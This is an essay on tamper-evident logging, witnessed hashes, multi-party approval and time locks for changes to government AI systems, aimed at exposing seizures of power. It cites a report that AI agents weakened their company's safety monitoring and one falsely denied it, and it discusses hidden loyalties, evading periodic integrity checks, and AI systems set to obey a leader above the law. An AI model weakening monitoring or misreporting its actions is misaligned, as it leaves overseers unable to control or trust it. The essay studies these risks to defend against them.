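On 6 March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for the whole US government, released a first draft of contract terms that deal directly with changes to AI models. After strong interest from contractors, it delayed adding the terms to its main supply contracts and extended the comment period to 3 April (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026).

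The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to:

- tell the agency within seven days of identifying a change that made the AI more biased, weakened its safety guardrails or made its answers less truthful
- make reasonable efforts to offer a new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days before a major replacement, or 15 days before a minor one
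- log and justify any human access to government data, and let the government see that log
- show which model handled a request and why
- keep relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident

These duties would have given an agency much better information about its supplier, but would have given others little information about the agency. If the ministry's own administrator edited the prompt, the contractor would have had nothing to report. If the minister asked the contractor to delete the signature check, the contractor would have reported the change to the ministry itself.

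For any individual order, the agency and the contractor could also have agreed to revise the section on change notices and the section that required logs of human access. That flexibility makes sense for ordinary purchases, but if both parties wanted to keep a change quiet, they could have used it to drop the notice.

The March draft counted system prompts and most logs of what the AI did as government data. The contractor had to delete this data and any customised models when the contract ended, unless the government told it otherwise in writing. This was meant to stop companies from keeping confidential material, but the contractor's copy might be the only evidence outside the ministry of which prompt the assistant had used. The clause could have required the contractor to deposit hashes with a court or audit office before deleting anything, since that office could hold the hashes without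 holding the data.

GSA published a revised draft in June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) report in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that it required 30 days' written notice before a planned material change and immediate notice of an emergency one. Each notice had to describe the change, the systems it affected, its drawbacks and any way to reverse it, which is close to what a useful log entry would contain. The draft also required audit logs that track the handling of government data without capturing the data itself. If system prompts still counted as government data, the contractor's log could not have included their text, though a hash would probably have been acceptable.

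Contractors objected to parts of the June draft. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, asked for a phased start and a lighter compliance burden. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia complained, mainly about open-source AI and the draft's rules on political neutrality.

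The final clause took effect on 19 October. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal purchasing regulation that needs no formal rulemaking beforehand. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explained that the clause stays in force until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule, and that officials can choose to add it to existing contracts. The final clause kept the seven-day notice. It also kept the buyer's right to try out a successor model and run its own tests, according to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

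Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause to the government's contracting officer within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This duty gives contractors no new channel to Congress or a court for reporting the agency's own misuse of the system.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act applies its main record-keeping duties to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in policing, migration, courts and public benefits. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help identify a risk or a "substantial modification". The developer and the authority using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Regulators can demand access to these logs, but the Act gives the public no right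 to read them.

Article 12 doesn't require hashes, signatures or copies held elsewhere. It is also vague about administrative changes. Developers must describe the relevant changes they make to a system in its technical documentation and keep that documentation for ten years, but an authority that edits its own prompt may not count as the developer unless the edit is substantial.

The justice ministry might even be exempt from Article 12. The Act exempts some systems that perform only "a narrow procedural task", and the ministry could argue that checking for a missing signature is such a task. The argument would be weaker if the assistant also assessed whether each detention was justified.

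These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in these fields. Public authorities that already use such a system have until August 2030, unless its design changes significantly before then.

The Act also creates an EU database in which developers and public authorities must register high-risk systems. Anyone will be able to search most of it. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national supervisors can read. Those supervisors are data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies, so someone outside the ministry will at least know that the system exists. But each entry describes a system and its purpose, not the changes made to it, so a tool like ICE's could lose its release recommendation without producing a new public entry.

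The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are probably the most useful ones to a usurper. If an agency also uses one of these systems for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that system.

### How long the records last

A log is no help to an investigator who arrives after its deletion date. It took 380 days for the public to learn that ICE's tool had stopped recommending release, which makes a reasonable test:

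| Rule | Minimum retention | Certain to exist after 380 days? |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 change records | The agency decides | No |
| M-21-31 security logs | 12 months active, 18 months cold storage | Yes, for most logs |
| GSA's March draft | 90 days after a security incident | No |
| AI Act logs | Six months | No |

Short retention limits are reasonable for usage logs full of personal data, but a government could keep the hashes of a change log forever at almost no cost.

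### An alleged request for accounts without logs

In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, an IT specialist at the US National Labor Relations Board, told Congress that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting team, had sought powerful accounts on the board's systems in early March. He said the accounts were to be exempt from the usual logging. The board investigates unfair labour practices, and its case files contain confidential statements from workers.

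NPR reported that an agency spokesman denied that DOGE had asked for or received access, and said the agency had looked into Berulis's concerns and found no breach of its systems. Gerald Connolly, then the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, asked the board's inspector general to investigate.

The agency's finding deserves some weight, because the agency had access to records that outsiders did not. But if accounts without logs existed, an internal search of the logs would be a poor way to find out how they had been used. Someone outside the agency therefore needs a record of any change to the logging settings before the change takes effect.

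The security controls that applied to the case files would also apply to an AI system. Federal rules in 2025 already called for logging privileged accounts. If the allegation is true, officials tried to get around those rules, and the public learned of it only because an employee, Berulis, spoke up. His disclosure reached the press about six weeks after the alleged request. With a tamper-evident log, outsiders could have checked part of what he said without having to choose between his word and the agency's. They would still have needed a separate list of the accounts on the system, because no one who wants to keep an account secret will voluntarily log it.

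### When an AI agent makes the change

In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its AI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Suppose the same thing happened at the justice ministry. An official asks an agent to clear a backlog of system warnings, and the agent switches off the use log because the log produces most of them. If the entry names only the official, she is blamed for a change she may not have wanted. Naming only the agent leaves nobody accountable and lets a plotter blame the software. SP 800-53 doesn't settle whom the entry must name, because it calls for the identity of the individuals or other entities involved, and the name of a software account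 could be enough.

A better entry would contain:

- the agent, including its model version and the particular session
- the person who gave it the task, with the exact instruction or its hash
- the person who gave it permission to change the logging settings
- anyone who approved the change before it took effect

The instruction matters most here, because a court could use its exact wording to tell whether the official had asked for the use log to be switched off or the agent had gone beyond an innocent request. The person who granted the permission should also explain why, since an agent that handles warnings rarely needs control over the logging.

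Agents should also have their own signing keys. If an agent signs with the official's key, the log will attribute the change to her, and she will find it hard to prove that she didn't make it. The entry must also come from a part of the system that the agent can't edit. OpenAI's second agent gave a false account of what it had done, so an agent's own report isn't good enough evidence for a log.

Naming the agent won't deter it as naming an administrator might deter her, because the agent has no job to lose. Any deterrent has to work on the people who deploy the agent and decide what it is allowed to access.

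### Fingerprints in several places

Forethought's 2025 report on coups recommended that AI developers keep the fingerprint of a newly trained model in several safe places and regularly check that the model still matches it. A plotter would then have to replace every copy of the fingerprint to replace the model unnoticed.

The report also says developers should share sensitive information about their AI with officials in the executive branch, legislators from all major parties, independent auditors and a significant number of their own employees. The same people could hold the fingerprints, and an opposition legislator who kept one would in effect be a simple witness.

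She would still need a way to fingerprint the model that is answering officials' questions. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose checking it periodically against a reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Detection depends heavily on how often the checks run. Suppose a plotter swaps in an altered model for three days in a 30-day month. One check at a random moment has a 10% chance of catching it, and ten independent random checks have a 65% chance. If the plotter knows the schedule, the chance could be zero. Attestation before every use, as in Apple's private cloud, avoids this reliance on timing.

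Because fingerprints can't reveal a loyalty trained into a model, Banerjee and Aarne also want records of training itself, possibly with a snapshot of the model at every step. They acknowledge that this would take a huge amount of storage. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, so snapshots of 100,000 steps would need 200,000 terabytes. Hashes of all the snapshots would take only 3.2 megabytes. A developer could keep every hash and only an occasional full snapshot. An auditor could then confirm that the surviving snapshots are genuine, but could not inspect the steps in between.

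### Use logs as federal records

In 2026 Forethought proposed that US law require comprehensive logs of how the government uses AI and designate them as federal records. Agencies may not destroy federal records without authority from the National Archives. An official who wiped the logs without that authority would therefore be breaking the law, even if no rule on AI prohibited deleting them.

This would help most with zero-retention contracts, under which AI companies keep no data, because the agency would have to keep the logs itself. The logs might also capture some administrative changes. If each log includes the standing instructions along with the official's question, investigators could see what day the instruction about unsigned orders disappeared.

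But making deletion illegal doesn't make it detectable. An agency could delete a week of logs and blame a faulty disk, or edit a few entries and keep the rest. To detect this, someone outside the agency would need to hold hashes of the logs. The law would also need an enforcer. In the federal government, that role falls largely to the archivist and the attorney general, both of whom the president appoints.

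Forethought's other proposals partly address this. It wants software to flag suspicious AI behaviour automatically to a congressional committee or a special court. It also wants the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to have more capacity to audit AI in national security, and whistleblowers in that field to be able to speak to Congress. It suggests enacting these measures through the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year.

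### Approval by several people

Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise a new model before it goes into service, and an independent check that the installed model is the one they approved. They also want tamper-proof logs of changes to the software that screens training data. For each deployment, the logs would record who approved it, what tests they ran and how the model was supposed to behave.

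The last item would be especially useful to a court. If the entry stated that the ministry's assistant must flag every unsigned detention order, nobody could later claim that flagging was optional. Banerjee and Aarne mostly discuss models, though they also worry about someone swapping a system prompt. A government should apply the same approval rule to prompts, thresholds, permissions and logging settings, which are much easier to change than weights.

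Each approver would sign the hash of the new prompt with their own key, and the server would refuse to load a prompt without enough signatures. The benefit depends on how independent the approvers are. If each has a 30% chance of refusing an unlawful change, independently of the others, then at least one of two refuses 51% of the time, and at least one of three 66%. If all three work for the same minister, they will probably give in together, and the third signature adds very little protection.

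Banerjee and Aarne describe this problem inside AI companies, where senior executives often have the authority to override security controls and can present unusual access as a business need. A minister can do much the same by calling something an emergency. Forethought's 2025 report recommends security that holds up against even the most senior insiders. For large military AI systems, it suggests requiring several high-ranking officials to approve an order, possibly with a veto for a court. The rules for an AI ministry log could similarly require one signature from outside the executive for the few most important changes, such as switching off the use log.

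AI agents should not count toward the number of approvers. Two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, and a hidden loyalty in the model would affect both. Banerjee and Aarne do suggest having systems from different developers check each other's work, which could help human approvers spot a harmful edit among routine ones.

### What more records would cost

Speed is a minor problem. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how long a program takes to record a decision about an AI request and return a signed receipt. The median was 0.14 milliseconds when the program didn't wait for the disk, but a crash could then erase the record. Waiting until the record was safely stored raised the median to 16 milliseconds, and the program handled about 242 requests a second, or nearly 21 million a day if they arrived evenly.

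The tests used one computer and a simple rule rather than a full AI service, so a real system would be slower. Still, a 16-millisecond wait would matter little for a prompt change, and officials would hardly notice it on an ordinary question.

The demand on people's time is a larger burden. Banerjee and Aarne write that many of their measures impose "significant productivity taxes" and that this makes companies reluctant to adopt them. If the ministry's assistant starts leaking personal data at 2 a.m., one administrator can fix the prompt in a minute, but finding two more approvers might take until morning. The ministry could let her act alone and have the change lapse after 24 hours unless the others sign. This exception should not cover logging settings, because a usurper could also do a lot in 24 hours.

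Letson and colleagues point out that model updates often shift performance slightly, and that a contractor needs good monitoring to notice and report a harmful shift within seven days. An agency that received a notice about every small shift would soon stop reading the notices. Logging each new version would be simpler, because the contractor would only have to record that it had changed the model and could test the consequences afterwards.

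The need for secrecy is the most serious objection to logs of AI use. A complete record of what intelligence analysts ask their AI would be a valuable target for foreign spies, and a record of what benefits officers ask would be full of private information. Forethought proposed in 2025 that the full information be shared with several trusted parties, and that independent auditors check the redactions in a published version. This is sensible, but the executive usually decides who gets security clearance, so a leadership that wanted to hide something could revoke an auditor's clearance. Change logs are easier to share, because most of their entries contain no personal data and cryptographic commitments can stand in for the classified ones.

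Forethought also concedes that rules like these may slow the government's adoption of AI, and that a democracy gains little from safeguards if it then loses to a foreign rival. This objection is stronger against some rules than others. Requiring three signatures for every routine update to a military system could cause serious delays in a war. Sending a hash of each update to an outside body would take almost no time, so governments have little reason to put it off until there is agreement on the harder proposals.

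Anyone adopting such a rule also has to consider who can repeal it. GSA can rescind its new clause by itself, and a company can quickly drop an internal policy. Forethought notes that laws are harder to establish but harder to remove. A president whose party controlled Congress could still get a logging law repealed, but the vote would be public.

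## Whether a log could expose a seizure of power in time

A log of administrative changes can help stop a seizure of power only if people read the entry, understand it and act before the usurper is secure. Nobody is known to have been attempting a coup in the cases below, but they give a rough idea of how long outsiders take to discover a change:

| Case | Record, and who kept it | Who noticed | Detection lag | Who could act |
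|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar's rogue Google certificate, 2011 | DigiNotar's own log files, mostly on servers the intruder controlled | A user in Iran | 49 days | Browser makers |
| Symantec's certificate for google.com, 2015 | Two public logs, run by Google and DigiCert | Google | 4 days at most | Google, through Chrome |
| ICE's removal of the release recommendation, 2017 | An internal email from ICE | Reuters | 380 days | A federal court |
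| Interception of jabber.ru, 2023 | Public certificate logs | The service's administrator | 90 to 184 days | The administrator |
| Fina's first certificate for 1.1.1.1, 2024 | Public certificate logs | A forum user | 561 days | Fina and Microsoft |
| Alleged unlogged accounts at the US labour board, 2025 | No public record | An employee | About six weeks until press reports | Congress and the inspector general |
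| Grok's lines on biased media, July 2025 | xAI's prompt history on GitHub | Readers of the history | Within 2 days | xAI |
| Return of Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | No public record | Users of X | Less than a day | xAI |
| Jump in Grok's scores, November 2025 | No public record | Researchers in Lisbon | About eight months until publication | xAI |

The median lag across the nine cases is 49 days. The sample is small, and the typical lag for hidden changes is probably longer, because the table can't include changes that nobody has discovered. The table also omits Estonia's hash calendar because there is no known public case of it exposing an altered record.

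A good record did not guarantee quick discovery. The certificates for jabber.ru and 1.1.1.1 went unnoticed for months in logs that nobody could secretly rewrite, while people noticed the return of Grok's old instructions within a day without any log.

### Four delays against one deadline

For a log to help in time, four delays together have to be shorter than the time the usurper needs:

```
publication + noticing + interpretation + response < time to secure power
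```

The time to respond to a change counts from the moment it takes effect. The detection lag covers only the time until the change is published and someone notices it, and the remaining steps can take longer. In the ICE case, the public learned of the change after 380 days, and another 650 days passed before a judge ordered the New York office to return to its earlier practices.

Coups are much faster. Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) counts a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz's *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (2021) uses ten days, to allow for the uncertain period just after a takeover. These thresholds classify outcomes, and Powell and Thyne call theirs "somewhat arbitrary", so they don't show how long a typical coup takes. Failed attempts can end even sooner. The Soviet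 plotters of 1991 removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, and South Korea's martial law in 2024 lasted six hours.

Only three of the nine changes in the table came to light within a week, and at that point nobody had begun to respond.

Neither set of coup data covers self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally takes extra power. The omission is serious here because a sitting leader already has legal control over much of the government's AI.

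Outsiders may have more time than these figures suggest, because plotters prepare. In the Democracy Paradox podcast interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh recalls officers who convincingly described their coup as a response to recent events, but he then found that they had started plotting years earlier. If plotters have to alter an AI system while they prepare, and a log records the change, outsiders have weeks or months to expose the plot. Plotters will therefore want to make the change as late as possible.

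### What soldiers expect of each other

Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win. This makes a coup a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him. Singh rejects the older views that a coup is a battle the stronger side wins or an election among officers.

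Suppose ten commanders will each obey the plotters only if they expect at least five of the others to obey. All ten will obey if they expect the others to, and none will if they expect the others to refuse. Either result is possible with the same commanders, weapons and opinions, so the plotters' main task is to change what the commanders believe about each other. According to a review in Australian Outlook, Singh calls this "making a fact", which means bluffing officers into thinking that most of the army has already joined.

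Singh's evidence includes a dataset of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and long interviews with officers in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of those officers said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. Some feared starting a civil war. Singh told Democracy Paradox that officers would back the side that seemed to be winning, even if they preferred the other, to avoid prolonged bloodshed.

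About half of military coup attempts succeed. Albrecht and colleagues counted 229 successes in 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017, and Singh counted 238 in 471 up to 2000. Both found that coups led from the top of the hierarchy succeed more often than coups from lower down. Singh argues that this is because senior generals have more control over what other officers hear. Plotters near the top are also more likely to control the body that runs a log, which would make the log less useful against them.

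Orbach, a historian of coups in Germany and Japan, accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In February 1936, rebel officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided commanders began to think they would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Almost nobody could openly defy him, and the rebels lost their support. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach thinks these plotters followed Singh's advice and failed. But Singh called the coup a textbook failure in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, because plotters also need to shut down the stations they aren't using.

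During a coup, a log entry would matter mainly by changing what officers expect. A colonel might be persuaded if the chief justice appeared on television with a printout and explained that the interior minister had taken control of the police dispatch system two days earlier. A tree head with seven valid signatures would mean little to him by itself. The log's readers therefore need to include people whom officers already trust, and those people need several ways to reach the public.

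### Seoul, 3–4 December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on a Tuesday evening. The constitution allows a president to do this but also lets parliament end it by a majority vote. His decree nonetheless banned all political activity, including parliament's. The night went roughly as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:00 | Special forces units receive orders to prepare for an operation |
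| 22:17 | The cabinet meets for five minutes, and most ministers object |
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 22:48 | Military helicopters begin asking to enter restricted airspace, and the capital's defence command refuses |
| 22:50 | Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung begins livestreaming on his way to parliament |
| 23:04 | Police block parliament's entrances |
| 23:31 | The helicopters get permission to fly |
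| About midnight | Enough lawmakers have arrived to hold a vote |
| 00:35 | The speaker reaches the main chamber |
| 00:47 | He opens the session |
| 00:40–00:50 | Yoon tells two commanders to break in and drag the lawmakers out |
| 01:02 | Lawmakers vote 190–0 to lift martial law |
| 01:11 | Troops begin to withdraw |
| 04:30 | The cabinet lifts martial law |

The lawmakers voted 2 hours and 35 minutes after the declaration. Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos* puts the vote a minute later. Rising and Kim (2024), in *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*, describe protesters surrounding a military vehicle and Lee asking citizens to help lawmakers get inside. Lee and the 67-year-old speaker both climbed over a fence. Eighteen of the 190 votes came from Yoon's party, according to ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention of South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol*.

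Reluctant officials helped too. The defence command held up the helicopters for 43 minutes because it did not know what the flights were for. The deputy head of the intelligence service testified that he had refused to help arrest politicians. The national police commissioner testified that he had ignored a request to track the politicians' locations because doing so without a warrant was illegal. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, said he had ordered his troops not to enter the chamber. Soldiers on their way to an election commission training centre drove slowly and stopped at rest areas.

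Some of this testimony came from people who had reason to make themselves look good after the attempt failed. The police commissioner, for example, also sent officers to support a raid on the election commission. Still, the vote went ahead with about 300 soldiers in the building, which suggests that many of them did not try very hard to stop it.

Yoon declared martial law on live television, so people learned of it immediately and a log would have added nothing that night. They also understood at once what the declaration meant and knew that parliament could reverse it.

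### If AI systems had carried out the orders

Suppose AI systems had been doing some of these officials' jobs, with standing instructions to put the president's orders first. An AI system that controlled the airspace could have approved the helicopters at 22:48. In the actual event, the first helicopters approached parliament 19 minutes after they got permission, so with the earlier approval they might have arrived at about 23:07, nearly an hour before enough lawmakers were there to vote. Another system could have located the politicians on the arrest list within minutes.

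Forethought also expects strikes and civil disobedience to become less effective if AI can replace the people who take part. Replacing them would require far more capable systems than governments had in 2024, but the airspace and location tasks would not.

AI systems could also have resisted more reliably than the officers did. South Korean law gives the president no power to suspend parliament and forbids arresting lawmakers under martial law unless they are caught committing a crime. A system that put those rules above the president's orders might have refused every illegal request, including the ones that officers obeyed. The outcome would have depended heavily on the systems' instructions.

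Logged AI instructions would also change Singh's coordination problem. Human commanders have no written record of whom they will obey in a crisis, so everyone has to guess. An AI system may have a standing written instruction that specifies whom to obey, and a log could let a court read it before a crisis. A loyalty trained into the weights would still be hidden. The court would also need to look for instructions telling the system to stand by in an emergency.

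How much warning a log could give depends on when the change is made. If an administrator had rewritten the instructions at 22:00 on 3 December, a log entry would have given at most 27 minutes' warning before Yoon declared martial law. But according to the indictment of the defence minister, Yoon had discussed martial law with him and others about ten times since March, and the minister had begun drafting the decree on 24 November. If they had altered military AI systems then, outsiders with access to the log would have had nine days' warning.

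In September, several opposition politicians publicly warned that Yoon was preparing martial law, and his office called the claim groundless. The politicians had no document that could settle the dispute. A log entry showing that a military AI system now put the president's orders above the law would have been much harder to dismiss, provided the opposition or a court was allowed to read it.

A tamper-evident record could also have helped afterwards. The constitution requires the prime minister and the relevant ministers to countersign such an act in writing, but Yoon had not prepared a written declaration. Hankyoreh reported that an aide drafted one later. The prime minister signed it, then asked for it to be destroyed. If officials had been required to submit a hash of every emergency decree to outside witnesses before it took effect, the later document would have had no matching entry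 from 3 December. Such evidence is useful when an attempt fails, as Yoon's did. A court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026.

### When the seizure takes months

A leader may instead take over institutions gradually. Suppose a government makes one change a month for 18 months, each putting another police, tax or election system under the control of the leader's office. If outsiders need 49 days to discover the first change, the government has made two by then. If they need 380 days, as in the ICE case, it has made 13 and has five left to make. A delay too long to help against a coup therefore still leaves some time to respond to a gradual takeover.

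Forethought similarly says, in a footnote to its policy proposals, that tools that help citizens share reliable information won't help against sudden takeovers that use advanced military technology, but could matter a lot when checks on power erode slowly.

A seizure of power can have lasting consequences even without military force. Leaders who consolidate power through a self-coup stay in office for an average of about 10.8 years afterward, compared with 5.4 years for leaders who enter by coup, according to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*. These averages don't show that the method of taking power causes the difference, since a sitting leader may have had stronger support from the start.

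In a slow seizure of power, more of the time goes to interpreting the log. Each change can have a respectable purpose, such as faster tax collection or better police coordination, and a court that examines them one at a time might reasonably approve every one. A monitor would need to look at the changes together, and could, for example, publish a monthly count of systems that let the leader's office act without another official's approval. A rise from two to 15 in a year would be easier to explain to legislators than a change to any single prompt.

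### One change under three kinds of log

In this invented example, a national police force uses an AI system to assign patrols to calls. At 20:00 on Monday, an administrator adds a line to its prompt that puts requests from the interior minister's private office first and exempts them from the duty officer's approval. The minister plans to use this at 04:00 on Wednesday to send patrols to parliament and to opposition leaders' homes. He expects to control both by 08:00.

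| Step | Daily log that nobody reads | Witnessed log with automatic alerts | Witnessed log with alerts and a 72-hour time lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry is published | Monday, midnight | Monday, 20:00 | Monday, 20:00 |
| Change takes effect | Monday, 20:00 | Monday, 20:01 | Thursday, 20:00 at the earliest |
| An outsider notices | Wednesday, 04:20 | Monday, 20:30 | Monday, 20:30 |
| Someone explains what it does | After the takeover | Tuesday, 10:00 | Tuesday, 10:00 |
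| A judge orders its removal | Never, or after the plot fails | Tuesday, 18:00 | Tuesday, 18:00 |
| The police comply | Never, or after the plot fails | Tuesday, 20:00 | Tuesday, 20:00 |
| Time to spare | None | 8 hours before the patrols leave | 48 hours before the change could take effect |

With the daily log, an accurate entry is public 28 hours before the patrols set out, but nobody opens it. The first warning comes from a neighbour who films police cars outside an opposition leader's house. If the plot fails, prosecutors can use the administrator's signature as evidence.

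With the witnessed log, the prompt takes effect only after outside witnesses have countersigned a tree head that includes it. Software compares the old and new text and sends an alert whenever a change affects whose requests come first, who must approve them or what the system records. The alert goes to duty staff at a court, the police ombudsman and the main parties. A court clerk reads it half an hour later and calls the ministry, which says it is preparing for a drill. The next morning, an engineer runs test requests on the system and shows that the minister's office can now redirect every patrol.

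The response in this example is optimistic because it assumes that a judge treats the case as an emergency and that the police obey her within two hours. In the Anthropic case, the California court took about two and a half weeks after the company sued to grant even a preliminary injunction.

A careful plotter would also adapt by making the change at 03:45 on Wednesday, 15 minutes before he needs it. The alert would go out a minute later, just over four hours before 08:00. The 24-hour response in the table would be far too slow, but the parties could still warn their leaders to leave home and tell lawmakers to go to parliament. In Seoul, 2 hours and 35 minutes were enough for that, although most people there were still awake.

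The time lock prevents such last-minute changes. To use the new instruction at 04:00 on Wednesday, the plotter would have to log it by 04:00 on Sunday and hope that nobody understood it for three days. He could instead phone police commanders directly, but he would then depend on people who could refuse, which is the check the log was meant to preserve.

The length of the lock should depend on how quickly people can respond. Suppose the administrator logs the change at 20:00 on Friday and nobody reads the alert until 08:00 on Monday. Only 12 of the lock's 72 hours would remain, but explaining the change, getting a court order and carrying out the order took nearly 24 hours in the example. The government could pay for weekend duty staff, or the rule could count only hours on working days.

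The lock also has to be outside the ministry's control. If the waiting period is a setting on the ministry's server, an administrator can change it. If the server checks the date on its own clock, she can move the clock forward three days. The server should get the time from the witnesses and load a prompt only after enough of them confirm that 72 hours have passed. This requires hardware that enforces the rule, as Apple's private cloud does for logged software, and someone other than the ministry should control that hardware.

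### Emergency overrides

Some changes can't wait three days. Suppose an update makes the tasking system send patrols to the wrong addresses. Someone could be killed before the lock expires, so the police need a way to fix the system immediately.

The safest override is to let staff restore the previous version immediately. Outsiders have already had time to examine that version, and the police know how it behaves. The court in the example also needs this exception, because without it the order to remove the minister's line would have to wait 72 hours. But the override should cover only the latest version that has completed its waiting period. Otherwise, if the police added a ban on unapproved arrests in March, an administrator could remove it without delay by restoring February's prompt.

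A repair that needs new text is riskier. The rule could allow it if two people approve, one of them from outside the executive, and everyone who watches the log gets an immediate alert. The rule could exclude changes to priorities, permissions, logging and the time lock itself, since such changes are rarely the only way to fix a dangerous fault.

Limits on what an emergency change may do matter more than limits on how long it may last. Making emergency changes expire automatically after 24 hours would not stop the minister in the example, who needs his instruction for only four hours, from 04:00 to 08:00. Yoon's martial law was over in six hours.

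The government's own declaration of an emergency shouldn't switch off the time lock, because a sitting leader may begin a seizure of power by declaring an emergency. An army at war may need faster changes. The law could allow faster changes to systems that operate abroad and keep the full waiting period for police and military systems that can act against people at home. Some systems fit both descriptions, so a court or legislative committee would have to decide how to classify them.

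### Why exposure might deter a plotter

Forethought argues that takeovers usually require secrecy, because too many people would oppose them if they knew. A log increases the number of people who might find out. Suppose a plot needs five separate changes to government AI, and each has a 20% chance of leading someone to discover the plot and stop it. If these chances are independent, the plot has a 33% chance of surviving all five changes, compared with 80% for a plot that needs only one. Logging would therefore deter complicated plots more than simple ones. It would be less valuable if several agencies shared one AI system, because a single edit could redirect all of them.

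Some indirect evidence suggests that the prospect of exposure and punishment affects plotters. Singh told Democracy Paradox that coups became less common after the Cold War, when foreign donors began cutting aid to governments that took power by force and regional organisations began suspending them. He thinks this probably had some deterrent effect, although superpowers also became less willing to encourage coups. Many plotters now insist that they were defending democracy, not staging a coup. A log entry from weeks earlier could make that story harder to maintain, particularly if foreign witnesses held a signed copy of the tree head.

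Singh suggests that a country like Britain may have few coups partly because its institutions would catch a plot early, but he says nobody knows whether the main reason is this, legitimacy or wealth. A log might strengthen such institutions where they already work. It would probably do less in the partly democratic countries where Singh finds coups most common, because they are less likely to have courts and police that would act on an alert.

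Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that leaders may think seriously about a coup only when they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards could prevent the attempt from starting. This is plausible for an official tempted by an unguarded system, but less convincing for someone like Yoon, who reportedly talked about emergency measures for almost a year and then went ahead despite opposition from most of his cabinet.

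### Acting openly, flooding and abolition

Leaders don't always need secrecy to seize power. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president openly announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put presidential directives first and check only minimally whether orders are legal. The media protest, officials resign, and the courts let the president proceed. A log would correctly record the changes to the AI systems but wouldn't prevent them.

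But acting openly gives opponents time to organise, and it requires the leader to defend the change before it has given him any extra power. In Seoul, opponents knew immediately what they had to reverse. A log that forces a leader to act openly therefore makes seizing power harder, though perhaps not hard enough to stop him if he is popular and the courts are friendly.

A leader could also flood the log with so many entries that readers miss the important one. Automatic sorting would help if the software always sent an alert for a change to whose orders the AI follows first, however many minor edits surrounded it. The rules could also limit such changes to one a week for each system and queue the rest. Automatic sorting works best for prompts and settings, which a program can compare line by line. New weights might contain the same instruction without any readable difference.

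Someone trying to seize power could simply abolish the log. Forethought argues that one person can't remove some safeguards alone, and that people will defend a safeguard more strongly if it works efficiently and they understand the reasons for it. Requiring the log by law and having an independent operator run it would both make it harder to abolish. If the operator has to publish a signed tree head every hour, a missing one would also alert the witnesses within about an hour. Officials could blame a power cut, so rules set in advance should require AI systems to keep running on their last approved version, and accept no new changes, while the log is down.

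### When an entry helps the usurper

The log could also help a plotter convince others that the seizure of power will succeed. If an entry proves that the minister's office now controls every police patrol, undecided officers may conclude that resistance is hopeless. Plotters have often had to bluff about how much they control, and a tamper-evident log would give them proof that everyone believes.

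*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) gives this worry a little support. It reports that country-years with coup attempts scored higher on an index of information reliability than those without, which is consistent with plotters coordinating more easily when they have better information. But this only compares averages, and the country-years with attempts were also less democratic. The comparison is weak evidence of how adding one log would affect an existing democracy.

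The same log can disprove a bluff. According to Orbach, Boris Yeltsin's side defeated a stronger group of plotters in 1991 partly by convincing the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The claim was false, and it helped the elected leader. With a trusted log, neither side could easily lie about which AI systems it controlled. This would help whichever side was really in control, so the log needs to expose a plotter before he gains control.

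With a time lock, the log entry shows that the minister wants control of the patrols before he has it, while officers know that a court can still stop him. Without the lock, he may already have control when the entry appears.

Sending alerts only to a court and a few legislators would also deny the plotter a public display of strength. But officers would not know that others knew about the plot, and that shared knowledge could persuade them to resist together. A reasonable compromise would be to give the recipients a few hours to check the entry and then publish it automatically, so that the plotter could not suppress it by pressuring them.

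### False plots and missing responders

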